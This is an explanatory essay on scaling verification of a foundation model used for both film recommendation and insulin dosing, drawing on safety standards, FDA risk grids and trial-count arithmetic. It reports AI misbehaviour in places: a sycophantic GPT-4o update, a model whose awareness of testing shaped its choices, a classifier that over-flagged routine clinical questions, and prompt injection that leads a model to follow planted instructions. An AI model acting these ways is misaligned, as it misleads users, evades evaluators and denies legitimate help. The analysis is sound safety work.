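# How much to verify a general AI model that serves both trivial and critical uses

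## One model in trivial and critical products

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a company trains on broad data, such as a large part of the public web, and that others can adapt to many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are examples. A small number of developers train such models, and a very large number of other organisations, called deployers, put them to use. Safety engineering has an old rule that the more harm a component's failure could do in its intended use, the more effort engineers should spend checking it. Applying this rule requires knowing what the component is for, and often nobody knows that about a foundation model.

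Two very different products might run on one model. One suggests films, for example to a viewer who types that she enjoyed a heist film and wants something lighter. The other advises people with diabetes on how many units of insulin to inject, based on their recent glucose readings, last meal and doctor's instructions. A poor film suggestion wastes an evening. Too much insulin can push blood sugar low enough to cause seizures or death, and too little lets it climb, which is also dangerous. The two product makers may never have heard of each other, but both send text to the same weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds.

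The insulin adviser resembles a real product. In December 2025 the US medical-device regulator, the FDA, cleared UpDoc, a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan set by their own clinician. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm does the dosing. Innolitics interprets the public documents the same way in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*. The adviser in the example goes further, because the model itself works out the dose.

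Real pairs of this kind already exist, though in most of them the critical use is less risky. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a video recommender, now in production at YouTube, that began as a Gemini 1.5 model. Dexcom (2024), which makes glucose sensors, uses Gemini models to write weekly tips on diet, exercise and sleep for wearers of its over-the-counter sensor Stelo. Dexcom chose a lower-risk product to start with. Stelo is for adults who do not take insulin, and its instructions tell them to take no medical action on the readings without consulting a professional, whereas patients rely on the company's other sensors to prevent emergencies. Dexcom's chief operating officer, Jake Leach, called Stelo "the right place to do this for the first time" in an interview carried by NBC Miami.

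OpenAI's models also serve both trivial and critical uses. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a buying guide that runs on a version of GPT-5 mini trained further for shopping. Six weeks later, OpenAI (2026) launched a set of hospital products that run on GPT-5.2. Clinicians use them to weigh medical evidence against a patient's circumstances and to draft discharge summaries. Gülen's *Netflix search now speaks fluent ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Netflix's conversational search, which recommends films, uses OpenAI's technology. Netflix describes the feature as a limited trial for a small set of members.

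In infrastructure, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body, has built an assistant called aLLarMa that answers control-room staff's plain-English questions about alarms on the electricity grid. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) says its guardrails have eliminated hallucinations (confident inventions by the model), but gives no measurements to support this strong claim. A 2026 update went beyond summarising by adding basic suggested actions. Google's own marketing describes deeper uses in the industry. Smith (2026), in *Resilient, Reliable, Ready*, describes software that NextEra Energy developed with Google's Gemini platform to coordinate generation, fuel and operating reserves. Google Cloud's *Westinghouse to Accelerate U.S. Nuclear Reactor Construction and Enhance Operations* (2025) reports a proof of concept in which Gemini helped to plan the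 construction of reactors, not their operation.

These examples show more clearly that one family of models serves both trivial and critical uses than that a single model does. GPT-5 mini with shopping training and GPT-5.2 have different weights, so a test of one may reveal little about the other. But it is also common for exactly the same model to serve both uses. Any business that buys access to GPT-5.2 can use it for discharge letters or gift ideas. ChatGPT also answers both kinds of question in the same window. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, and that over 40 million people ask about it every day.

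### From model to product

A product maker can either pay to use a model through a programming interface (an API) or, if the developer has published the weights, download them and run the model on its own machines. With an API, the product maker sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, and the weights stay with the developer. EPRI's alarm assistant can use either a downloaded model on a local server or laptop or a leading commercial model through an API.

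The product maker then adds more layers to the model. It writes standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, that the model receives before the user's input, such as to suggest only films in the catalogue or never to exceed the doctor's maximum dose. It may add retrieval, which searches for relevant documents and places them in the model's input, as OpenAI's hospital product does with medical studies and a hospital's own policies. It may connect tools so that the model can query a database or run a calculator. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. Finally, the product maker may fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset. This changes the weights themselves, so it may change behaviour the developer had checked.

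At YouTube, He et al. changed Gemini extensively. They gave it a new vocabulary in which short strings of tokens stand for videos, trained it on roughly 260 billion tokens of viewing histories and video descriptions, and then fine-tuned it to predict the next video a user would click on. Whether the result is still Gemini is partly a matter of taste. Most product makers change the model far less, and control over something like the insulin adviser would typically be divided as follows.

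| Layer | In the insulin adviser | Who controls it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The general model | The developer | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |
| Instructions | Maximum dose, when to send the user to a doctor | The product maker, under the developer's platform rules | The product maker sees its own, and perhaps not the developer's |
| Retrieved documents | The clinic's dosing protocol | The product maker or the clinic | Whoever maintains the collection |
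| Tools | Feed of glucose readings | The product maker or an outside supplier | Each supplier, for its own tool |
| Filters | Block on doses outside a set range | Developer and product maker, separately | Each of them, for its own filter |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training on past clinic conversations | The product maker | The product maker; the developer, if it hosts the training |

The last column is the troublesome one. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each party usually sees only the parts it manages, so typically nobody can observe the whole chain. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database supplies his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the case a mental-health crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response.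 A passing complaint becomes a formal report, although each component did roughly what its maker intended. Publishing the model's weights would let outsiders inspect only one link in that chain, since the database, the classifier and the instructions can all stay closed.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer may not know that the company fine-tuned it or why.

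### What the safety terms mean

Engineers use the words "verification", "validation" and "assurance" more strictly than other people do. Verification means checking whether a system meets its stated requirements. If the specification forbids any dose above 20 units, for example, verification includes checking whether the adviser ever gives one. Validation means checking whether the system does the right job for the people who will use it. An adviser could meet its whole specification and still be wrong for pregnant patients, because nobody wrote a requirement about them. The phrase "verification effort" is looser and covers all the testing, analysis, review and monitoring that go into showing that a system is safe enough for its use. This effort produces assurance, which is justified confidence that the system is safe enough, together with the evidence for it.

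A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a displayed dose that is ten times too large. Whether harm follows depends on who sees the dose and what they do next, so the context of use matters. This term means the task, users, setting and authority that a system has in a particular application. Nurses using an app designed for them will treat the dose as a suggestion and check it, while a frightened patient using a patient app at night will take the same dose almost as an order.

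Kush Varshney, then a researcher at IBM, took a definition of risk from the engineering literature that suits machine learning well. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost passes some threshold, and defines risk as the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Often they are unknown, which Varshney calls epistemic uncertainty, meaning that someone could in principle gather the missing knowledge but may never do so in practice. Safety then means reducing both the risk and the uncertainty.

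Ordinary training works on the first and neglects the second. Write X for the inputs, Y for the right answers, h for the model and L for the loss, a measure of how far an answer is from the right one. The quantity to minimise is the average loss over all the cases that the system could meet,

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)].

Nobody has all those cases, so training minimises the average over the m examples to hand,

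R_emp(h) = (1/m) · Σ L(h(x_i), y_i).

With enough examples, the second figure approaches the first, provided that the examples come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Varshney worries that they may not, and that rare cases may be missing altogether, leaving the model's answers on those cases to depend on biases built into the training method. Even a model with an excellent average may do badly on the few patients a small clinic sees. The loss also doesn't account for harm to people unless someone builds that in, so an error of four units counts the same for a large adult as for a small child.

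### Varshney's Type A and Type B

With these definitions, Varshney sorted the applications of machine learning into two types. In Type A, a prediction supports a decision that can change someone's life, as in medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. In Type B, the stakes are low and the scale is large, as when a streaming service decides how far to compress a video or a web portal decides which news story to put on top. Varshney and Alemzadeh's *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) places media recommendation in the low-harm group, with advertising and spam filtering, and medical treatment among the consequential decisions. So the film recommender is Type B and the insulin adviser is Type A.

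Varshney gives two reasons why safety matters much less in Type B. First, errors do less harm. Second, there is less doubt about whether the training data represent the cases the system will handle, because the training sets are enormous and the owner can experiment on live users and average the results over millions of clicks. In Type A, there is usually such doubt, and the system may make only a few predictions.

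The YouTube recommender illustrates both reasons. It trains on roughly 250 million examples a day, and He and colleagues tested it by adding its suggestions to the live service and measuring the effect on views and satisfaction. They also report that the model generates identifiers that belong to no video at a rate of under 5%, which they call very low. That is low for videos, since the system can presumably drop a bad identifier and show something else. A 5% rate of invented insulin doses would be too high, and it would be unethical to measure that rate by trying the doses on patients.

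Varshney notes that low stakes and low uncertainty need not go together, but that sorting applications by either one happened to give the same two groups. That coincidence held when each application had its own model. Wang and colleagues describe this older practice, in which a developer began with a defined task, gathered data for it, often worked alongside the customer, and usually built a new model for a new task. Anyone who knew an application's type therefore also knew the type of its model.

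A foundation model breaks this link. The film recommender is still Type B and the insulin adviser is still Type A, but the model they share now belongs to both types, and neither of Varshney's reasons gives its developer much guidance. The harm an error causes depends on the product that uses the model. Scale removes uncertainty only about cases that resemble the data. The model was trained on more data than any recommender of 2016, and millions of people use it every day, as they might a Type B product, but a billion conversations about films provide almost no evidence about a patient whose kidneys are failing and whose need for insulin has just dropped.

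Testing the model by itself does not easily close the gap. Evaluators can test a single-task system on held-back cases with known outcomes and count its errors. Wang and colleagues note that a general model offers no such obvious target, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, which are often only tenuously connected to performance on a particular real task. Treating every general model as Type A would mean verifying the film recommender as rigorously as a medical device, while treating every one as Type B would let the insulin adviser rely on evidence fit for films. The integrity levels in safety standards do not settle the matter either, because they set the rigour required of a function by the harm its failure could do, and a general model's function is still open.

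### Four answers

The question is who should verify what, and how thoroughly, when one model serves both trivial and critical products. The first answer is that the developer should verify the model thoroughly enough to cover the serious uses others will make of it. The second is that the deployer should verify each use, testing the finished product as rigorously as its context demands. The third is that the developer should state the conditions under which its evidence holds, while the deployer checks that the product meets them and tests whatever that evidence doesn't cover. The fourth is to keep general models out of critical functions, or to use them there only within a design that limits what they can do, as UpDoc's fixed dosing algorithm does.

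## How much testing a given harm demands

Whoever verifies the insulin adviser will need to know when to stop testing. Engineers in older industries use integrity levels to decide this, but the criteria for those levels differ between industries, and few of the levels translate into a number of tests.

### Grades of rigour

Many of these schemes descend from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the circuit that closes a valve when a tank overfills. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety function and compare that with how often they could tolerate it. Suppose a vessel would burst about once in 10 years without protection, and the engineers can tolerate one burst in 50,000 years. The safety function must cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. That requirement falls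 in level 3 of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below.

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure when needed (functions that rarely act) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in frequent or constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
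| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

If the analysis calls for more risk reduction than SIL 4 provides, engineers have to add a different kind of protection, such as a pressure relief valve.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function in a particular setting. Vendors advertise "SIL 3" parts, but whether a part's failure is dangerous depends on how the part is used. Under the draft scope of the standard's next edition, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, engineers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but that part gets no final SIL. So a developer could not properly sell a language model as "SIL 3".

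The failure rates in the table suit hardware, which wears out at measurable rates. Software fails because of mistakes already in it, so for software IEC 61508 mostly grades development methods. Aviation relies on methods even more heavily. DO-178C, which US, European and Canadian authorities use to approve airborne software, assigns no failure rate to software. Engineers choose a level based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, and that level determines how many objectives they must meet and how many need an independent check.

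| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Many of the objectives concern tracing code back to requirements and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome. These measures work poorly for a language model because it performs much the same arithmetic whatever the user types. A single question about heist films exercises practically the whole program without testing how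 the model answers questions about insulin.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades a hazard by three factors: how severe the injuries could be, how much of the time the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how likely an ordinary driver is to prevent the injury. A hazard that scores highest on all three gets level D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Each step down on any factor lowers the level by one, through C, B and A to "quality management", where ordinary good practice is enough. Loss of braking on all four wheels rates D, loss on the rear wheels alone rates C, and a failed tail light rates A. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) says the levels determine how rigorous analysis, design and verification must be. The driver can intervene to prevent harm, much as the nurse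 can by checking the insulin adviser's dose.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, has three classes. Class A covers software that cannot cause an unacceptable risk of injury, class B covers possible injury that is not serious, and class C covers possible death or serious injury. According to MathWorks, which sells engineering software, manufacturers classify by the worst hazardous situation a malfunction could produce after accounting for risk controls outside the software. By that rule, the insulin adviser belongs in class C unless an external control removes the danger.

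Both IEC standards are under revision. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that two levels will replace the three medical classes, with B and C merged. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, a committee has discussed an approach in which manufacturers might in effect keep B and C separate within the merged level. Critical Software, an engineering company, expects the new edition in early to mid 2027. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The 2010 edition remains current until the third is published, probably in early 2027 according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

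The third edition sorts AI algorithms into technology classes. The draft scope at BSI covers class I, and covers class II only with extra requirements from another document. It mentions class III only in a note that engineers may apply integrity levels to the hardware class III algorithms run on. A deployer whose language model fell into class III would get little help from the new edition in verifying the model itself.

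### Influence and consequence

A language model often supplies only part of what goes into a decision, and the schemes above don't grade the size of that part separately. ASME V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for simulating medical devices, bases the evidence a computer model needs on both how much a decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The standard is meant for physics-based models, but the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies its main ideas to AI that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

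A company following the method first states the question it wants the model to help answer. It then defines the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question. Next it separately rates model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the significance of the harm if the answer is wrong. It rates decision consequence as though the model did not exist, considering both severity and probability. Together the two ratings give the model risk, which the FDA defines as the possibility that the output leads to a wrong and harmful decision, "and not risk intrinsic to the model". The same model can therefore have a different risk rating for each use.

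The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. It would rely on the model alone for this decision, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction far from treatment, so consequence is also high, and so is the model risk. In the second example, an AI system inspects images of vials to check that each contains the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means before release, which lowers the model's influence, so the model risk is medium.

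The risk rating then determines how much evidence the FDA asks for. For some low-risk models, it may ask for only minimal information about how the company built and tested the model. For high-risk models, it may ask for everything on a long list and more, with stricter performance criteria. Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, applies this to a shared algorithm, which might need only light internal validation when it flags manufacturing anomalies for a person to review, but a full independent assessment when it supports a claim about clinical safety.

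The same reasoning applies to the insulin adviser, although it is not a drug submission. If a patient injects whatever dose the adviser recommends, the model has high influence over a high-consequence decision. Having a nurse calculate the dose separately reduces the model's influence but not the consequence of a wrong dose. The influence stays as high as before if the nurse simply approves every suggestion, even if the documents describe a separate calculation. The film recommender also has high influence, because it alone picks the film, but almost nothing is at stake. A grid that treated influence and consequence as interchangeable would rate it medium, the same as the vials. Multiplying the size of a loss by its probability avoids that result but requires numbers that the FDA's method does not.

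The guidance still appears to be a draft. Comments closed in April 2025, and both the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page and a law firm's alert from late August, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), describe it as one. The alert also likens the FDA's proposed grid for generative AI devices to this one. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left, though the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority. Even a final version would contain only recommendations, since FDA guidance is generally not binding.

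### Counting failure-free trials

None of this gives a tester the number of insulin questions to put to the adviser. Under some strong assumptions, a short calculation does.

Suppose every answer has the same chance p of being a harmful failure, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that n answers in a row are all free of harmful failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to rule out a failure rate of p or worse with confidence C, say 95%. So she needs a run long enough that a system failing at rate p would get through it with probability at most 1 − C:

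(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, the tester needs about 3/p trials for 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Raising the confidence to 99% increases this only to about 4.6/p, but each tenfold reduction in p requires ten times as many trials.

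The figures below, invented for illustration, apply this to the two products. Each product is allowed an expected loss of $100 a day. Dividing that by the number of answers a day, and then by the loss per failure, gives the product's maximum failure rate.

| | Film recommender | Insulin adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a day | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Loss per failure | $0.01 | $100,000 |
| Tolerable loss a day | $100 | $100 |
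| Tolerable failure rate p | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Failure-free trials needed at 95% | 299 | About 3 million |
| Time for live use to produce that many answers | Under half a minute | Over 8 years |

The adviser needs about 10,000 times as many trials, and each one takes more work to judge. Anyone can judge a film suggestion at a glance, but a clinician might need five minutes to judge a dose. At that pace, 3 million judgements would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of one person's full-time work.

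An adviser that only just met the limit would almost certainly fail this test. If its true rate of harmful errors were half the limit, it would have about a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without a harmful error. At a tenth of the limit, it would have about a 74% chance. A tester can decide in advance to allow one harmful error, but the test then needs about 4.7 million trials.

Equal dollar losses can also come from very different outcomes. At the $100 limit, the recommender disappoints 10,000 viewers a day, while the adviser gives one harmful dose roughly every 1,000 days. The recommender's failures probably fall below Varshney's threshold for harm. Many people would refuse to treat any number of disappointed viewers as equivalent to a harmful dose. The $100 limit is a choice about what to tolerate, and the formula only calculates the consequences of that choice.

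### How effort grows with harm

People often say that verification should be proportional to risk. Whether this is literally true depends on what the tester is trying to achieve and on how quickly verification reduces risk. For another illustrative comparison, let L be the loss per failure and N the number of uses, and hold everything except L fixed.

If the tolerable total loss is a fixed amount B, then p = B/(NL), and the tester needs n ≈ 3NL/B trials. The number of trials is therefore proportional to the harm a failure does. A failure of the adviser does 10 million times as much harm as a failure of the other product, but people use the adviser a thousandth as often, so it needs 10,000 times as much testing.

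Suppose instead that there is no fixed limit and the aim is to keep the total of testing costs and expected losses as low as possible. Let each unit of effort cost c, and let the remaining failure rate after n units be a/n, where a is a constant. The total cost is

cn + NLa/n,

and it is lowest where one more unit of effort costs exactly as much as it saves, at n = √(NLa/c). Effort now rises as the square root of the harm. A failure 10,000 times as costly justifies only 100 times the effort.

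The remaining failure rate might also fall exponentially, as r₀e^(−kn), where r₀ is the starting rate and k measures how quickly the work reduces it. The cheapest amount of effort is then

n = (1/k) · ln(kNLr₀/c),

which rises only as the logarithm of L. If every 100 hours of work halved the remaining risk, making a failure 10,000 times as costly would justify about 1,330 extra hours, however much work the product already warranted. When the logarithm is negative, no effort pays for itself at all, which may well be true of some film recommenders.

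Random testing followed by repair probably behaves more like the square-root case. A fault that affects a share q of all cases goes undetected in n random tests with probability of about e^(−qn), so its expected failure rate after testing is about qe^(−qn). This rate falls exponentially with n for any single fault, but a program usually has faults of many sizes, and testing removes the common ones early and leaves the rare ones. For a given n, the expected failure rate is highest for a fault of size q = 1/n, at about 0.37/n, so the rate from the worst remaining fault falls only in proportion to 1/n. Even this slower reduction assumes that each repair removes a fault without creating another, which is doubtful for a language model because training it to correct one answer changes weights that all its answers share. Exponential reduction is more plausible where several independent checks on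 the output each stop a fixed share of the errors.

In aviation, verification effort seems to grow more like the logarithm of the harm than in proportion to it. US guidance on aircraft systems allows a failure with major effects about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion, a limit 10,000 times stricter. Yet the number of software objectives rises only from 62 to 71. That count understates the extra work, since level A, the level for catastrophic failures, also requires harder tests and six times as many independent checks, but nobody does 10,000 times as much work. Engineers can do less because much of their confidence comes from having written the software requirement by requirement. A language model's weights aren't written that way, so someone verifying one has to rely more on tests, where effort grows faster with harm.

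### What the trial count assumes

The formula works only if the test cases resemble real use. Suppose one question in 10,000 comes from a patient with failing kidneys, and the adviser recommends too much insulin to these patients every time. Its true rate of harmful errors is then at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. A tester who drew 3 million cases at random from real use would expect about 300 of these errors. A tester who drew them from a clinic that treats no such patients would see none and would declare the adviser safe. Testers can check such groups separately, but only if someone has thought of them, and holding each group to the same limit takes another 3 million cases.

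The cases must also be independent. A tester short of patients could take 3,000 real cases and have a computer rephrase each in 1,000 ways, making 3 million prompts. But if the adviser gets a condition wrong, it will probably do so in most of the phrasings. At worst, the prompts provide little more evidence than 3,000 trials, enough to support a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000.

The system must also stay the same. A new model version, an edited system prompt or a new set of retrieved documents makes it a different system, so strictly the count restarts from zero. The adviser would need over eight years of live use to produce 3 million answers, and few product makers will leave everything unchanged for that long. The patients may change even if the software doesn't. The FDA uses the term "data drift" for cases where new inputs come to differ from the training data and performance changes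 with them.

Someone must also be able to recognise a failure. The test depends on whether even one dose in 3 million trials was harmful, but clinicians who misjudge one dose in 1,000 would make about 3,000 mistakes over those trials. Most would be false alarms, which a second opinion could correct with extra work, but nobody would notice a harmful dose that a clinician had passed as safe.

### Very low failure rates

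Even with perfect test cases and perfect judges, showing that a failure rate is very low can take too long to be practical. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about flight software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. By the rule of three, showing that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. Butler and Finelli also considered the usual workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. Engineers can multiply the versions' failure rates only if the versions fail independently. Experiments had found that programmers tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs, and showing by test that the versions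 are independent enough takes about as long as testing the whole system. Two products built on the same foundation model are even less likely to fail independently.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a long clean record should lead people to believe. Take someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and regards every value of p as equally likely. After n successes, the probability that the next n trials also succeed is

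(n + 1)/(2n + 1),

which is very close to one half. So 3 million safe doses would, by themselves, justify only about even odds that the next 3 million will all be safe. Someone with good reasons to expect a low rate could be more confident, but the extra confidence comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini looked at the likely candidates, including experience with similar products, good development practice and mathematical proof. They thought all of them useful and none strong enough to support one failure in a billion hours.

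The adviser's limit of one harmful dose in a million is far less extreme, and a company with enough money and time could test for it. The limit is still ten times stricter than the strictest SIL 4 figure for a function that rarely acts, although the comparison is rough because the adviser acts all the time.

When counting failures in tests cannot give enough assurance, engineers search for failures deliberately. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, studied an AI model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery, where a bad estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, a runaway rise in temperature. They regard such models as too opaque for inspection or formal proof to establish that they meet their safety requirements, so they list several other methods alongside statistical testing. Testers can disturb the inputs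 to see whether the output stays sensible, ask specialists to devise hard cases, or search for inputs that make the model fail by using its gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input.

These methods find failures that random sampling would take years to reach. But cases that a tester chose for their difficulty don't resemble ordinary use, so the tester can't use the formula to calculate a failure rate from a clean result. A clean result is more reassuring the more thoroughly the tester searched. Thoroughness is easier to judge for a battery estimator, which takes a few sensor readings, than for an insulin adviser, which takes anything a patient can type.

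## The case for verifying the model at its developer

The first answer is that the developer should do the largest share of verification, before anyone builds a product on the model. Its supporters rarely claim that this is enough on its own. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) defends a moderate version against Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that "blanket statements excluding one or the other are not helpful".

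*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposes that developers should need a regulator's approval before selling a model, with the burden of proof on the developers, because the model is "the most obvious point at which risks can proliferate". The institute interviewed 20 experts about whether regulators could oversee foundation models as the FDA oversees the riskiest medical devices.

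### Defects that every product inherits

A flaw in the weights reaches every product that uses them, unless another layer of the product catches it. Suppose a hospital uses ten AI products, each with a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given month. If they run on ten independent models, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is 1 in 10²⁰. If they run on one model and the faults come from its weights, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of faulty products is the same either way, but with one model the hospital may lose a product and its backup together. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) warns of such cascading failures where hundreds of applications depend on a single model.

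On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people and encourage their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. The case supports testing at the developer, because one more test there might have protected everyone, but it also shows how much that protection depends on the developer thinking of the right test.

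A fault in a developer's safeguards can also spread to the products built on the model. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, smaller programs that look for dangerous requests and send the ones they flag to a weaker model. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Fixes Claude Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* (2026), the biology classifier was flagging routine clinical questions, and an update in August cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Product makers could not have fixed that classifier themselves.

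Some shared failures have nothing to do with the model's quality. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that customers lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. More testing by Anthropic would not have kept those customers' products running.

Errors also recur across models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If wrong answers fell at random, two models would match at most a third of the time on questions with four or more options. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A hospital that buys a second model to check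 the first therefore gets less protection than it would if the models' errors were independent. A test that every developer has to run could reveal a weakness common to the whole industry, whereas a product maker testing one model would see the weakness only in that model.

### What only the developer can see

A product maker can test a model as much as its budget allows, but it usually can't find out what data the model was trained on. This matters even for a simple test such as a medical exam. If the exam questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than medical skill. The developer is in the best position to check whether they were.

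The developer can also look inside the model. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to review its behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the test transcripts, the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. A hospital that uses the model through an API sees only its answers, so it couldn't tell a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test from one that always behaves well. Publishing the weights would let outsiders run similar tools, though it wouldn't give them the training data.

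Outsiders sometimes can't be sure which model they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent evaluators ran into this problem with Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged questions. The coding app recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal, and evaluators had to either count it as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8. These two methods measure different things, and only one may match what a customer's product does.

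The developer also decides when the model changes, and can test each new version before anyone depends on it. A hospital has to restart its count of failure-free trials with each new version.

### One test for many products

Testing upstream can also be both cheaper and more thorough. Suppose 100 products run on one model, each with the same number of uses N and the same loss per failure L, and count only failures that come from the model itself. As in the earlier cost comparison, let each unit of testing cost c and leave a failure rate of a/n after n units. A product maker working alone keeps its total cost lowest by doing

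n₁ = √(NLa/c)

units of testing. A developer that counts the losses in all 100 products does

√(100NLa/c) = 10n₁.

| | 100 product makers test separately | The developer tests once |
|---|---|---|
| Units of testing by each tester | n₁ | 10n₁ |
| Total units of testing | 100n₁ | 10n₁ |
| Failure rate left in each product | a/n₁ | a/(10n₁) |

When the developer tests the model for all 100 products, it does ten times as much testing as any one product maker would, but total testing and the failure rate both fall by nine-tenths. This result assumes that the developer cares about losses that fall on other people, which it may not, and that its testing is equally relevant to every product. If only a third of each product's testing concerns behaviour that all the products share, sharing that work can save at most a third of the total.

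Resistance to prompt injection is an example of shared behaviour. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, and the model may follow them instead of its user's. Any product that retrieves outside documents is exposed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, gives an average defence success rate of 99.79% in one set of these attacks, up from 96.23%. The share of attacks that got through fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. Every product that moves to the new model should get some of that benefit, although the attacks it faces may differ from those OpenAI tested.

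Product makers can't share a test of insulin dosing in the same way, because it is no use for a film recommender or an assistant that summarises alarms on the electricity grid.

### Hazards that come with any use

Some hazards don't depend on what a product is for. A viewer could ask the film recommender to find a security flaw in a hospital's network. The product maker's instructions and filters might block the request. If they fail, the model's abilities and safety training determine whether the viewer gets useful help, and both came from the developer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The maker of a film app is unlikely to employ anyone who can test a model for this ability, or for the ability to help with biological weapons.

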